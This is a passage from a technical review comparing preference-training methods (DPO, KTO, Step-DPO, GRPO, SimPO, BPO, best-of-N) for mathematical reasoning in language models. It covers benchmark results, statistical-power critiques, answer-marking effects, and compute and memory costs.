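$$\mathcal{L} = w_q \mathcal{L}_q + w_m \mathcal{L}_m + w_a \mathcal{L}_a + w_y \mathcal{L}_y.$$

This weights the segments differently, but it doesn't locate mistakes. All ten steps in the example would fall in the reasoning segment and get the same weight.

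The training pairs came from a mathematics question-and-answer site, and GPT-4.1 rewrote them into segments. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final stage of HiPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.2% to 90.1% and MATH-500 accuracy from 60.1% to 66.5%, while plain DPO reached 77.8% and 60.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on GSM8K, barely changed on MATH-500, and fell by 4.2 points on a third mathematics test. The DPO baseline used the original responses, so GPT-4.1's rewriting may account for some of HiPO's lead. Training Qwen on the answer segment alone lowered its average over five tests by 6.3 points.

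Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, apply Step-DPO to long reasoning traces. They locate the first error by hand in 100 wrong traces and find that its position varies widely. Their system alternates between a planner, which writes a short description of the next step, and an executor, which carries it out. Both are trained on step pairs over several rounds, with new samples and an updated reference model each round.

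To form a pair, Xiong, Payani and Fekri estimate the chance that each of two candidate steps will lead to a right answer. They keep the pair if the logarithms of the two chances differ by more than 0.4, so that one step is at least about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the other. Counting successes among eight continuations would be too noisy, because the estimates for two steps with even odds of success would differ by that margin about half the time. They therefore combine the eight continuations with a learned estimate of whether a partial solution will succeed.

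They also compared DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO without the planner, using the same data budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight solutions per problem.

| Model | MATH-500: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | AIME 2024: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
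| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 32.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Step-DPO's lead over DPO is much larger here than in the 2024 experiments, at 10 to 12.5 points on AIME. This may be because long traces contain more sound steps that are penalised under an outcome label. Adding the planner raised the Llama model's AIME score further, to 53.2%, but replacing Step-DPO with DPO in the full system reduced the score to 38.1%.

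GRPO did about as well as Step-DPO on AIME and slightly better on MATH-500, although its rewards depended only on the final answer. It trains on groups of newly sampled solutions, so the upward and downward updates on correct steps are more likely to cancel out. Step labels may therefore matter most when a method learns from a small, fixed set of pairs.

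## A controlled comparison across model sizes: the 240-run study of 2026

The experiments so far differ in their models, data, training settings and test software, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap between DPO and KTO comes from the loss. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) held most of these fixed across about 240 training runs, using one code base, one family of models and one set of training problems. KTO finished 2.1 points ahead of DPO on a small model and 3.6 points behind on a larger one. Either gap could be due to chance, and some of the bigger differences between methods come from how the tests marked answers.

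### Four sizes of one model

Li trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. DPO and KTO used pairs of the models' own solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT used the dataset's human-written solutions, so it differs from the preference methods in its data as well as its loss. The online reinforcement-learning method was a form of GRPO that sampled four new solutions per problem.

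Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that KTO's inventors recommend starting with. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA adapters, and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the solution's length.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
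|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Li emphasises that the ranking of methods changes with model size. As the models get larger, SimPO moves from last place to first, while SFT starts as the best of the methods without fresh sampling and ends with almost no gain. A model that already solved three quarters of the problems may have had little to learn from the human-written solutions.

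The clearest result is that online reinforcement learning did best at 1.5 billion parameters. Its three runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, compared with 53.9% to 55.2% for SFT and 48.2% to 49.6% for DPO. This agrees with the earlier evidence in favour of fresh solutions. But the details of the method matter a great deal, since two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on the same model. Li had no reinforcement-learning runs on the two larger models, so it is unknown whether the lead would hold at those sizes.

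### Right answers in the wrong format

The 3-billion-parameter model looks worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly because of how Li marked the answers. The scores above come from strict marking, which accepts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Lenient marking also accepts numbers written in other ways. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking.

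The next table compares the two kinds of marking. The 3B scores come from Li's original runs, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B after SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B after DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B after SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B after SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B after DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B after KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
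| 7B after SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT and DPO raised the 3B model's score by 6 or 7 points under strict marking but lowered it by 19 or 20 under lenient marking. After SFT, the gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the lenient score fell, though Li treats the narrowing as a partial repair of the formatting.

Marking also affects the order at 7 billion parameters. Under lenient marking, DPO comes first and SimPO is barely ahead of SFT. Lenient marking can pick out the wrong number, for example if a model keeps writing after its answer, so it isn't always fairer than strict marking. Such errors may explain why SimPO's lenient score is almost 5 points below its strict one. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO (85.8%) and DPO (85.0%) are about level, followed by KTO (82.5%) and SFT (80.3%). DPO's lead over KTO then shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.5.

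Li attributes DPO's 68-point jump between the 3B and 7B models to size. Under lenient marking the jump is about 42 points, so a large part of the 68 points came from formatting.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the same problem in models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Lyu saved each model's answers from before and after training and marked them with a program that could read several formats. On 500 science questions, one Qwen model gained 30.6 points when marked by a program that looked only for a boxed answer, but 9.8 points when marked by Lyu's program. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, formatting accounted for 82% of the reported gains on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics.

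On GSM8K and MATH-500, however, Lyu found that formatting explained almost none of the gain, because the models nearly always boxed their answers even before training. Mathematics tests therefore avoid this problem only when the starting model already writes answers in the expected format, which Li's 3B model did not do.

### Repeated runs that were all the same run

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result depends on these choices. In Li's original runs, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The software that shuffled the training data had used its default seed each time, so the three runs were identical.

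Li found the error, fixed it and retrained the 1.5B models. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and none of its three new runs reached the original score. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The three KTO runs scored 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for KTO's 2.1-point lead over DPO is wide, from about −3 to 7 points. In a separate set of runs with five seeds per method, the lead was only 0.7 points.

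Some of Li's figures also understate the variation between runs. Li's two DPO runs on the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and Li reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate for a small sample divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 2.8.

Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the error. The reported standard deviation of zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO comes from pairs of identical runs, and KTO has a single score. LoRA adapters normally start from random values, so the seed probably failed to set those values as well as the data order.

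*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an idea of the missing variation between runs. Changing only the seed for LoRA training made results vary about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. For a model that scores 84% on GSM8K, the usual standard error is 1 point, so the standard deviation between runs might be about 2 points. Two runs of the same method would then typically differ by about 3 points, which is close to DPO's 3.6-point lead over KTO.

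Two pairs of identical scores also need checking. SimPO scored 6.90% on the 3B model with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in its original full fine-tuning run. Li takes the small differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning as evidence that LoRA did not cause the change in the methods' ranking at 7B. But two different ways of training would rarely get the same number of questions right twice, and an error in saving or testing the models could also produce identical scores.

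### What five seeds can detect

In the largest part of the study, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. None scored significantly higher than DPO, and only SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point, and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

Five seeds are too few to support that conclusion. Let $d$ be the true difference between two methods divided by the standard deviation between runs. With $n$ runs per method, the statistic in a t-test varies around roughly

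$$\delta = d\sqrt{n/2},$$

which is $1.58\,d$ for five runs. At the ordinary 5% significance level, the statistic must exceed 2.31. Li divided that 5% by 19 to allow for the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.30. To pass these thresholds 80% of the time, $\delta$ must be about 3.2 or 5.4. Dividing by 1.58 gives the smallest differences that the experiment could reliably detect.

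| | One test at 5% | Corrected for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the t-statistic | 2.31 | 4.30 |
| $d$ needed for 80% power | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| The same in GSM8K points | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Power if $d$ is 0.8 | 20% | 2% |

The third row uses a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the median across the 20 methods. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or $d = 0.8$. The actual power at that value of $d$ is about 20%, and 2% after the correction. Reaching 80% power would take 26 seeds per method, or about 50 after the correction.

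Gains of several points are therefore still possible. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with an uncorrected 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9. DPOP scored 3.9 points higher, with an interval of 0.8 to 6.9. If Li's version of DPOP is the one described earlier, both losses directly keep the probability of the correct solution high. ORPO and DPOP were the best two of 19 alternatives, and top scorers in a group that large usually look better than they are, so these results justify running more seeds but don't prove an improvement.

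Li also used default settings for each loss instead of tuning them. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses for all five seeds. Li always took the model's most probable next token, so identical training should produce identical test scores, but every method's accuracy varied between seeds. Until someone resolves this contradiction, even the standard deviations are uncertain.

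### Almost no differences on MATH

On the full MATH test, the 1.5B model scored 26.50% after DPO and 26.64% after KTO, a difference of seven problems out of 5,000. SFT scored highest, at 27.04%, and online reinforcement learning, which led by a wide margin on GSM8K, came fourth. All five methods Li tested were within 0.54 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

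Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly for problems like those used in training. The MATH result fits that conclusion, but it is weak evidence about which method is better at learning competition mathematics, because every model was trained on GSM8K. If that training left MATH accuracy roughly unchanged, all the methods would score about the same. On three general reasoning tests, every trained 1.5B model's average was within 0.3 points of the original model's.

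### Earlier comparisons

An earlier comparison favours KTO. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi and three co-workers trained three versions of Mistral 7B on chat preferences and tested them on GSM8K. KTO scored 34.7% and DPO 30.6% when starting from an SFT model, 42.2% and 36.0% from the pretrained model, and 38.3% and 33.6% from Mistral's instruction-tuned model. KTO's lead of 4 to 6 points is more than two standard errors in all three cases. But Meng's team had found KTO 1.5 points behind DPO on Mistral's instruction-tuned model.

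Saeidi's team used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ throughout. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues criticise the fixed $\beta$ in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They compared DPO and three other losses that depend on the gap between two responses with four losses that score each response separately. On a chat benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap-based losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the others 13.5% to 17.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups showed no clear difference. On mathematics with Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap-based losses did as well as the others or better.

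KTO was not one of the eight, but a close relative was. With its reference point at zero and equal weights, KTO's loss on a pair is

$$\big[1-\sigma(\hat r(y_w))\big] + \big[1-\sigma(-\hat r(y_l))\big] = 1 - \sigma(\hat r(y_w)) + \sigma(\hat r(y_l)).$$

Apart from the constant, this is APO-Zero, one of the losses that score each response separately. It reached 17.3% on the chat benchmark, against 19.0% for DPO. The result is probably relevant to KTO too, because KTO's inventors say that the reference point can be set to zero after SFT on the same desirable solutions.

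Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses like APO-Zero use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt up or down, which does not improve their order. They expect this to matter when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. Li's results show a similar pattern, with DPO and KTO about level on the small models and DPO ahead at 7B. But SimPO, one of the best methods in the tuned chat comparison, did badly on Li's smaller models, which suggests that default settings can understate what a method can do.

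Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, searched more widely, with over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. With the larger of their two judges, DPO's summaries beat those of the SFT model 69% of the time, compared with 57% for KTO. On prompts about helpful and harmless behaviour, the rates were 69% and 59%. They used only 200 prompts and estimate that the judge was right about 70% of the time, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, and they did not test mathematics.

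Tuning each method thus seems to help DPO match or overtake KTO. The main exception is in the SimPO paper, where KTO led by 16.7 points on Mistral 7B even though Meng's team had tuned the learning rate for each method.

### A large gain for one DPO variant

Papers that introduce a new loss often report larger gains than Li found. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the gap in DPO's loss with the smaller of two numbers:

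$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\hat r(y_w),\, -\alpha\,\hat r(y_l))\big).$$

BPO's loss can fall below its starting value only if the correct solution becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. In the earlier example, where the log-ratios fell to −5 and −25, it would rise from 0.693 to 0.974.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO averaged 46.7% on five mathematics tests, 5.7 points above DPO's 41.0%. The abstract gives the lead over DPO as 11.7 points, but that is BPO's gain over the untrained model, which averaged 35.0%.

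Most of that lead comes from the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. BPO solved nine of them and DPO two. On the other four tests, BPO led by an average of 1.2 points, though it trailed by 8 points on one of them. Scores on a test as small as the AIME can be unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Sun and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

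Their DPO baseline may also be weak. They used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times the rate at which DPO ruined the reasoning of Xiong and colleagues' maths agents. Here, DPO cut the model's AIME score from seven problems to two. A loss that protects the correct solution could have a large advantage at a high learning rate and a much smaller one at a lower rate.

BPO also got its best score with a different curve from DPO's. With DPO's logistic curve and the same $\alpha$, BPO averaged 44.5%, close to DPOP's 44.9%. DPOP's lead over DPO was 3.9 points, about the same as in Li's experiment on another model and test. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they make it more plausible that protecting the correct solution helps.

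### No reward model in the comparison

Li's code base includes 51 training algorithms, but the study tests neither majority voting nor best-of-N selection with a reward model. Every score comes from a single solution per problem. The study therefore can't show whether best-of-N would beat DPO or KTO at any model size, and Li's ranking of what matters most, from model size down to the loss function, doesn't cover choosing among several solutions.

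Spangher and colleagues included best-of-N distillation, which they call best-of-N cloning, with two to eight samples per prompt. With the larger judge, it nearly matched DPO on summaries, at 68%, but fell behind on the helpfulness prompts, at 58%. This method fine-tunes on selected responses, so it doesn't provide the comparison missing from Li's study. The 1.5B model would be a good choice for that comparison, which the Eurus study also lacked, because Li has already trained it with properly varied seeds.

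## What each method costs in labels, training and use

DPO and KTO take more compute to train than an outcome reward model, but best-of-N takes more compute to answer each question. Which method takes less compute overall therefore depends mainly on how many questions the model will answer. For a training set about the size of one round of the Llama-2-70B experiment, DPO takes less total compute than best-of-16 after about 3,900 questions, based on a rough count of arithmetic operations.

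### Counting operations

Suppose the solver and the judge each have $P$ parameters, every solution has $T$ tokens, and reading the problem takes no computation. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so generating a solution takes about $2PT$ operations. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure. Scoring a finished solution in one forward pass also takes about $2PT$. Training on a solution takes about $6PT$, because the forward pass takes $2PT$ and computing the gradients takes twice that.

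Each DPO pair takes $16PT$ of compute: $12PT$ to train the policy on two solutions and $4PT$ for the reference model to score both. Each KTO example takes $12PT$: $6PT$ for training, $2PT$ for the reference model to score the solution, and $4PT$ for both models to score a mismatched solution, which is needed to estimate the reference point $z_0$. The total falls to $8PT$ if the developer sets $z_0$ to zero, which Ethayarajh and colleagues allow after SFT on the same desirable solutions. Each ORM example takes only the $6PT$ for training.

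In use, best-of-16 generates and scores 16 solutions per question, which takes $64PT$. A model trained with DPO or KTO can answer with one solution, which takes $2PT$. The table applies these figures to 60,000 pairs, or the same 120,000 solutions taken individually.

| | DPO | KTO | Best-of-16 with an ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the 120,000 solutions | 240,000PT | 240,000PT | 240,000PT |
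| Training, one pass over the data | 960,000PT | 1,440,000PT, or 960,000PT with $z_0 = 0$ | 720,000PT |
| Each new question | 2PT | 2PT | 64PT |

The first two rows are one-time costs. All three methods can share the same solutions, so the first row cancels out of any comparison. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the general rule for the break-even point, which is the extra one-time cost divided by the saving per use:

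$$\frac{960{,}000PT - 720{,}000PT}{64PT - 2PT} \approx 3{,}900 \text{ questions}.$$

KTO breaks even at the same point with $z_0 = 0$, and after about 11,600 questions otherwise. The break-even point also depends on the number of samples. DPO needs about 17,000 questions to break even against best-of-4, and fewer than 1,000 against best-of-64. Majority voting over 16 solutions takes $32PT$ per question and no one-time compute. To break even against voting, DPO therefore has to offset the compute used to generate its training solutions as well as to train, $1{,}200{,}000PT$ in all, which takes 40,000 questions.

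These amounts are small in absolute terms. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 300-token solutions takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. One Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), running at 40% of its peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, would need about 84 minutes. The difference between DPO and ORM training is about 21 minutes.

### Making and marking the solutions

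Pang and colleagues generated 30 new solutions to each of about 7,500 problems in each of four rounds. Generating the solutions for one round took $450{,}000PT$ of compute, nearly half as much as one pass of DPO training.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that labelling single outputs as good or bad is cheaper and faster than collecting preferences between outputs. This matters when people do the labelling, but a program can produce either kind of label for almost nothing. In mathematics, KTO saves data by using solutions that DPO would discard.

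Building preference pairs can mean discarding a large share of the problems. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated five solutions per problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept only problems with two or three right answers. With ordinary sampling, 3,610 problems gave 1,097 pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best right solution and the best wrong one. Scoring a solution with a model that large takes almost nine times as many operations as generating it with the smaller model. Choosing one right and one wrong solution at random would make this scoring unnecessary.

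They also tried a tree search, which explores several partial solutions before completing the most promising. By their count, it used 2,336 tokens per problem, 4.85 times the 482 used by ordinary sampling. The search was very small, with two simulations of one step each. The solver trained on its pairs was slightly worse, with a best score of 79.0% on GSM8K, against 80.7% for the one trained on pairs from ordinary sampling.

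The 4.85 figure may be too high. The 482 tokens cover only one solution, while the paper describes picking five at the end of a search. If a single search supplied all five, the two approaches would use about the same number of tokens. But the count for the search leaves out the prompts, while the count for ordinary sampling includes them.

Step labels can take far more compute to produce than outcome labels. GPO, for example, samples four continuations after every step. For a solution with ten steps of equal length, generating these continuations takes about $36PT$ of compute, compared with $2PT$ for the solution itself.

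### Memory

Full fine-tuning usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In DPO and KTO, the reference model adds 2 bytes per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this comes to 112 gigabytes for an ORM and 126 for DPO or KTO, not counting the memory for the text.

Some of the hardware choices in the experiments follow from these figures. Li ran each DPO or KTO job on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and found full fine-tuning infeasible at 7 billion parameters. LoRA adapters avoid most of the memory use because the frozen weights need no gradients or running averages. Switching the adapters off recovers the starting model, so it can serve as the reference without a second copy.

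The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take 140 gigabytes of memory. Training it with DPO takes an estimated 1,260 gigabytes, almost twice what one machine with eight A100s holds. Pang and colleagues generated solutions on eight V100 GPUs with 256 gigabytes in total, but trained on 64 A100s with 5,120 gigabytes.

Developers can avoid holding the reference model in memory during DPO training by computing and storing its probabilities beforehand. Running KTO without a reference model also saves this memory, but it lowers GSM8K accuracy. KTO needs at least two solutions at a time to estimate $z_0$, the same number as in one DPO pair, so processing solutions singly doesn't save memory compared with pairs.

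In use, the comparison reverses, and best-of-N needs more memory because it runs a judge as well as a solver. A 7-billion-parameter solver takes about 14 gigabytes, and a judge of the same size doubles this. Still, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reports large gains on mathematics from a small solver and judge that together used much less memory than a 32-billion-parameter model.

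### Reported training times

The table compares the estimate with measured times on one H100. The estimate assumes that SFT uses only the correct solution in each pair, while DPO and KTO use both.

| | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate per pair | 6PT | 16PT | 24PT |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Li, 7 billion parameters with LoRA | about 330 minutes | about 360 minutes | about 460 minutes |
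| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 11.0 hours | 32.6 hours | – |

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models on a task outside mathematics, DPO took 3.0 times as long as SFT, close to the estimate of 2.7. These runs used LoRA, which reduces the work of computing gradients, but they also recomputed parts of the forward pass to save memory, which roughly cancels the reduction.

Li's times put the methods in the expected order, but the differences are much smaller than estimated. The times are a poor test of the estimate because they don't increase in proportion to model size. SFT and DPO took 12 to 13 minutes on the 3-billion-parameter model, less than on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while SFT took about 27 times as long on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 3-billion-parameter one. Loading, saving and other overheads probably took up much of the time in the shorter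 runs.

Online reinforcement learning took considerably more compute. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it ran for about 84 minutes on two GPUs, six times as long as SFT. It used 2.8 GPU-hours against 0.23 for SFT, a factor of 12. With four new solutions per problem, generation takes $8PT$ operations and training takes $24PT$, together 5.3 times as many as SFT on one solution. Slow generation and idle processors could account for the rest of the difference. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning took even longer, 183 minutes, so the software evidently affected running time more than the operation count did.

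Tuning can take more compute than the final training run. Dokmeci and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO on each dataset, out of 76 training runs in all. If DPO needs eight runs and the ORM only one, the break-even point rises from 3,900 questions to about 112,000. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 1,578 GPU-hours for training and 500 for evaluation with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its purpose was to map the effect of DPO's settings, so ordinary users would need far less. Li's entire study of about 240 runs, mostly with default settings, took roughly 235 GPU-hours and cost about $700.

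### What could move the break-even point

The estimate doesn't account for accuracy. In the Full-Step-DPO experiment, using the scorer to choose among eight solutions from the original Mistral solver gave a MATH score 2.7 points higher than taking one solution from the trained solver. If the scorer was as large as the solver, selection used $30PT$ more compute per question. That is about $1{,}100PT$ per extra right answer, as much as generating 550 solutions. The extra compute may be worthwhile for checking an engineering calculation but not for homework help.

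Operation counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. A model generates one token at a time, and a 7-billion-parameter model must read 14 gigabytes of weights for each. This takes an H100 about 4 milliseconds, roughly 300 times as long as the arithmetic would at peak speed. But one reading of the weights can serve many solutions, so on an otherwise idle processor, 16 parallel samples may take little longer than one. On a busy server, the extra samples take capacity from other users. Training and scoring process all the tokens of a solution together, so they avoid most of this delay.

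A judge with a tenth of the solver's parameters would reduce the compute for best-of-16 to about $35PT$ per question and the compute for training the judge to $72{,}000PT$. DPO would then use less total compute than best-of-16 only after about 27,000 questions. However, the smaller judge might be less accurate. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines this trade-off in a search that checks partial solutions. Using a large judge less often gave low accuracy with little compute, but with more compute it reached a higher peak accuracy than using a small judge often.

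Judges that write out their checks use far more compute than estimated. Singhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write checks about twice as long as the solutions, and ran up to 32 checks per solution. With 32 checks, best-of-16 would take $2{,}080PT$ per question. Their judge beat majority voting when both had the same number of solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. The test had only 128 MATH problems, but the researchers found the same pattern with other models.

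Longer reasoning traces increase the compute for training and use in the same proportion, so they don't change the break-even point if $T$ is the same in both. But the estimate omits attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all earlier ones, and so does the similar formula in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). In a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model when about 27,000 tokens precede the current one. A method that changes solution length also changes the compute needed for each answer.

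### Dividing compute between training and sampling

A developer with a fixed compute budget can also choose how to divide it between training and sampling. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) accounted for repeated sampling when choosing how large a model to build. A budget that allows one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model allows ten from a 7-billion-parameter one. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that planning for many samples favours much smaller models trained on much more text. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results for larger ones are extrapolations. The analysis also measures success by pass@N, which assumes a perfect judge that uses no compute. Running a judge as large as the solver would halve the number of samples the budget allows.

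In reinforcement learning, most choices about compute concern sampling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats the total number of generated solutions as the main constraint and divides it among problems per batch, solutions per problem and update steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also considers model size and the compute needed to run a reward model, so a better reward model is worth using only if it helps more than the extra samples that compute could have generated.

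A little sampling before training can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj and Srivastava, 2026) first generates a small batch of solutions to estimate how often the starting model solves each problem. It then removes problems that are too easy, keeps only some of those the model never solves, and varies the number of solutions per problem during training. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of the baselines with 2.5 to 3.1 times less training compute, including the initial sampling.

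The same idea works when answering questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) gives every question a few samples, then spends the rest of the budget on questions where the first answers disagree. This raised average accuracy by 2.3% across five models and five benchmarks, without using more samples or a judge. Best-of-N could save samples similarly, which would delay the point at which DPO needs less total compute.

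Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, compared training a model with sampling it more often. They used SFT and DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to solve reasoning problems with a logic program. Training raised the accuracy of single attempts on 180 held-out problems from 65.7% to 86.9%. A perfect judge choosing among 16 attempts by the original model would have reached 91.1%, but those attempts used 27 times as many tokens as one attempt by the trained model. The same judge would have reached 94.8% with four attempts by the trained model, and the original model's 16 attempts used 6.6 times as many tokens as those four. Part of the saving came from shorter attempts, since training reduced their length from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

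The token counts leave out training compute, and DPO may not have been the best use of it. Ganguly and colleagues also trained a model with further SFT in place of the DPO stage, using the same number of operations. On five harder benchmarks with 200 problems each, 60.3% of the DPO model's attempts were right, compared with 59.1% of the SFT model's. Both models got all four attempts right on about 44% of problems.
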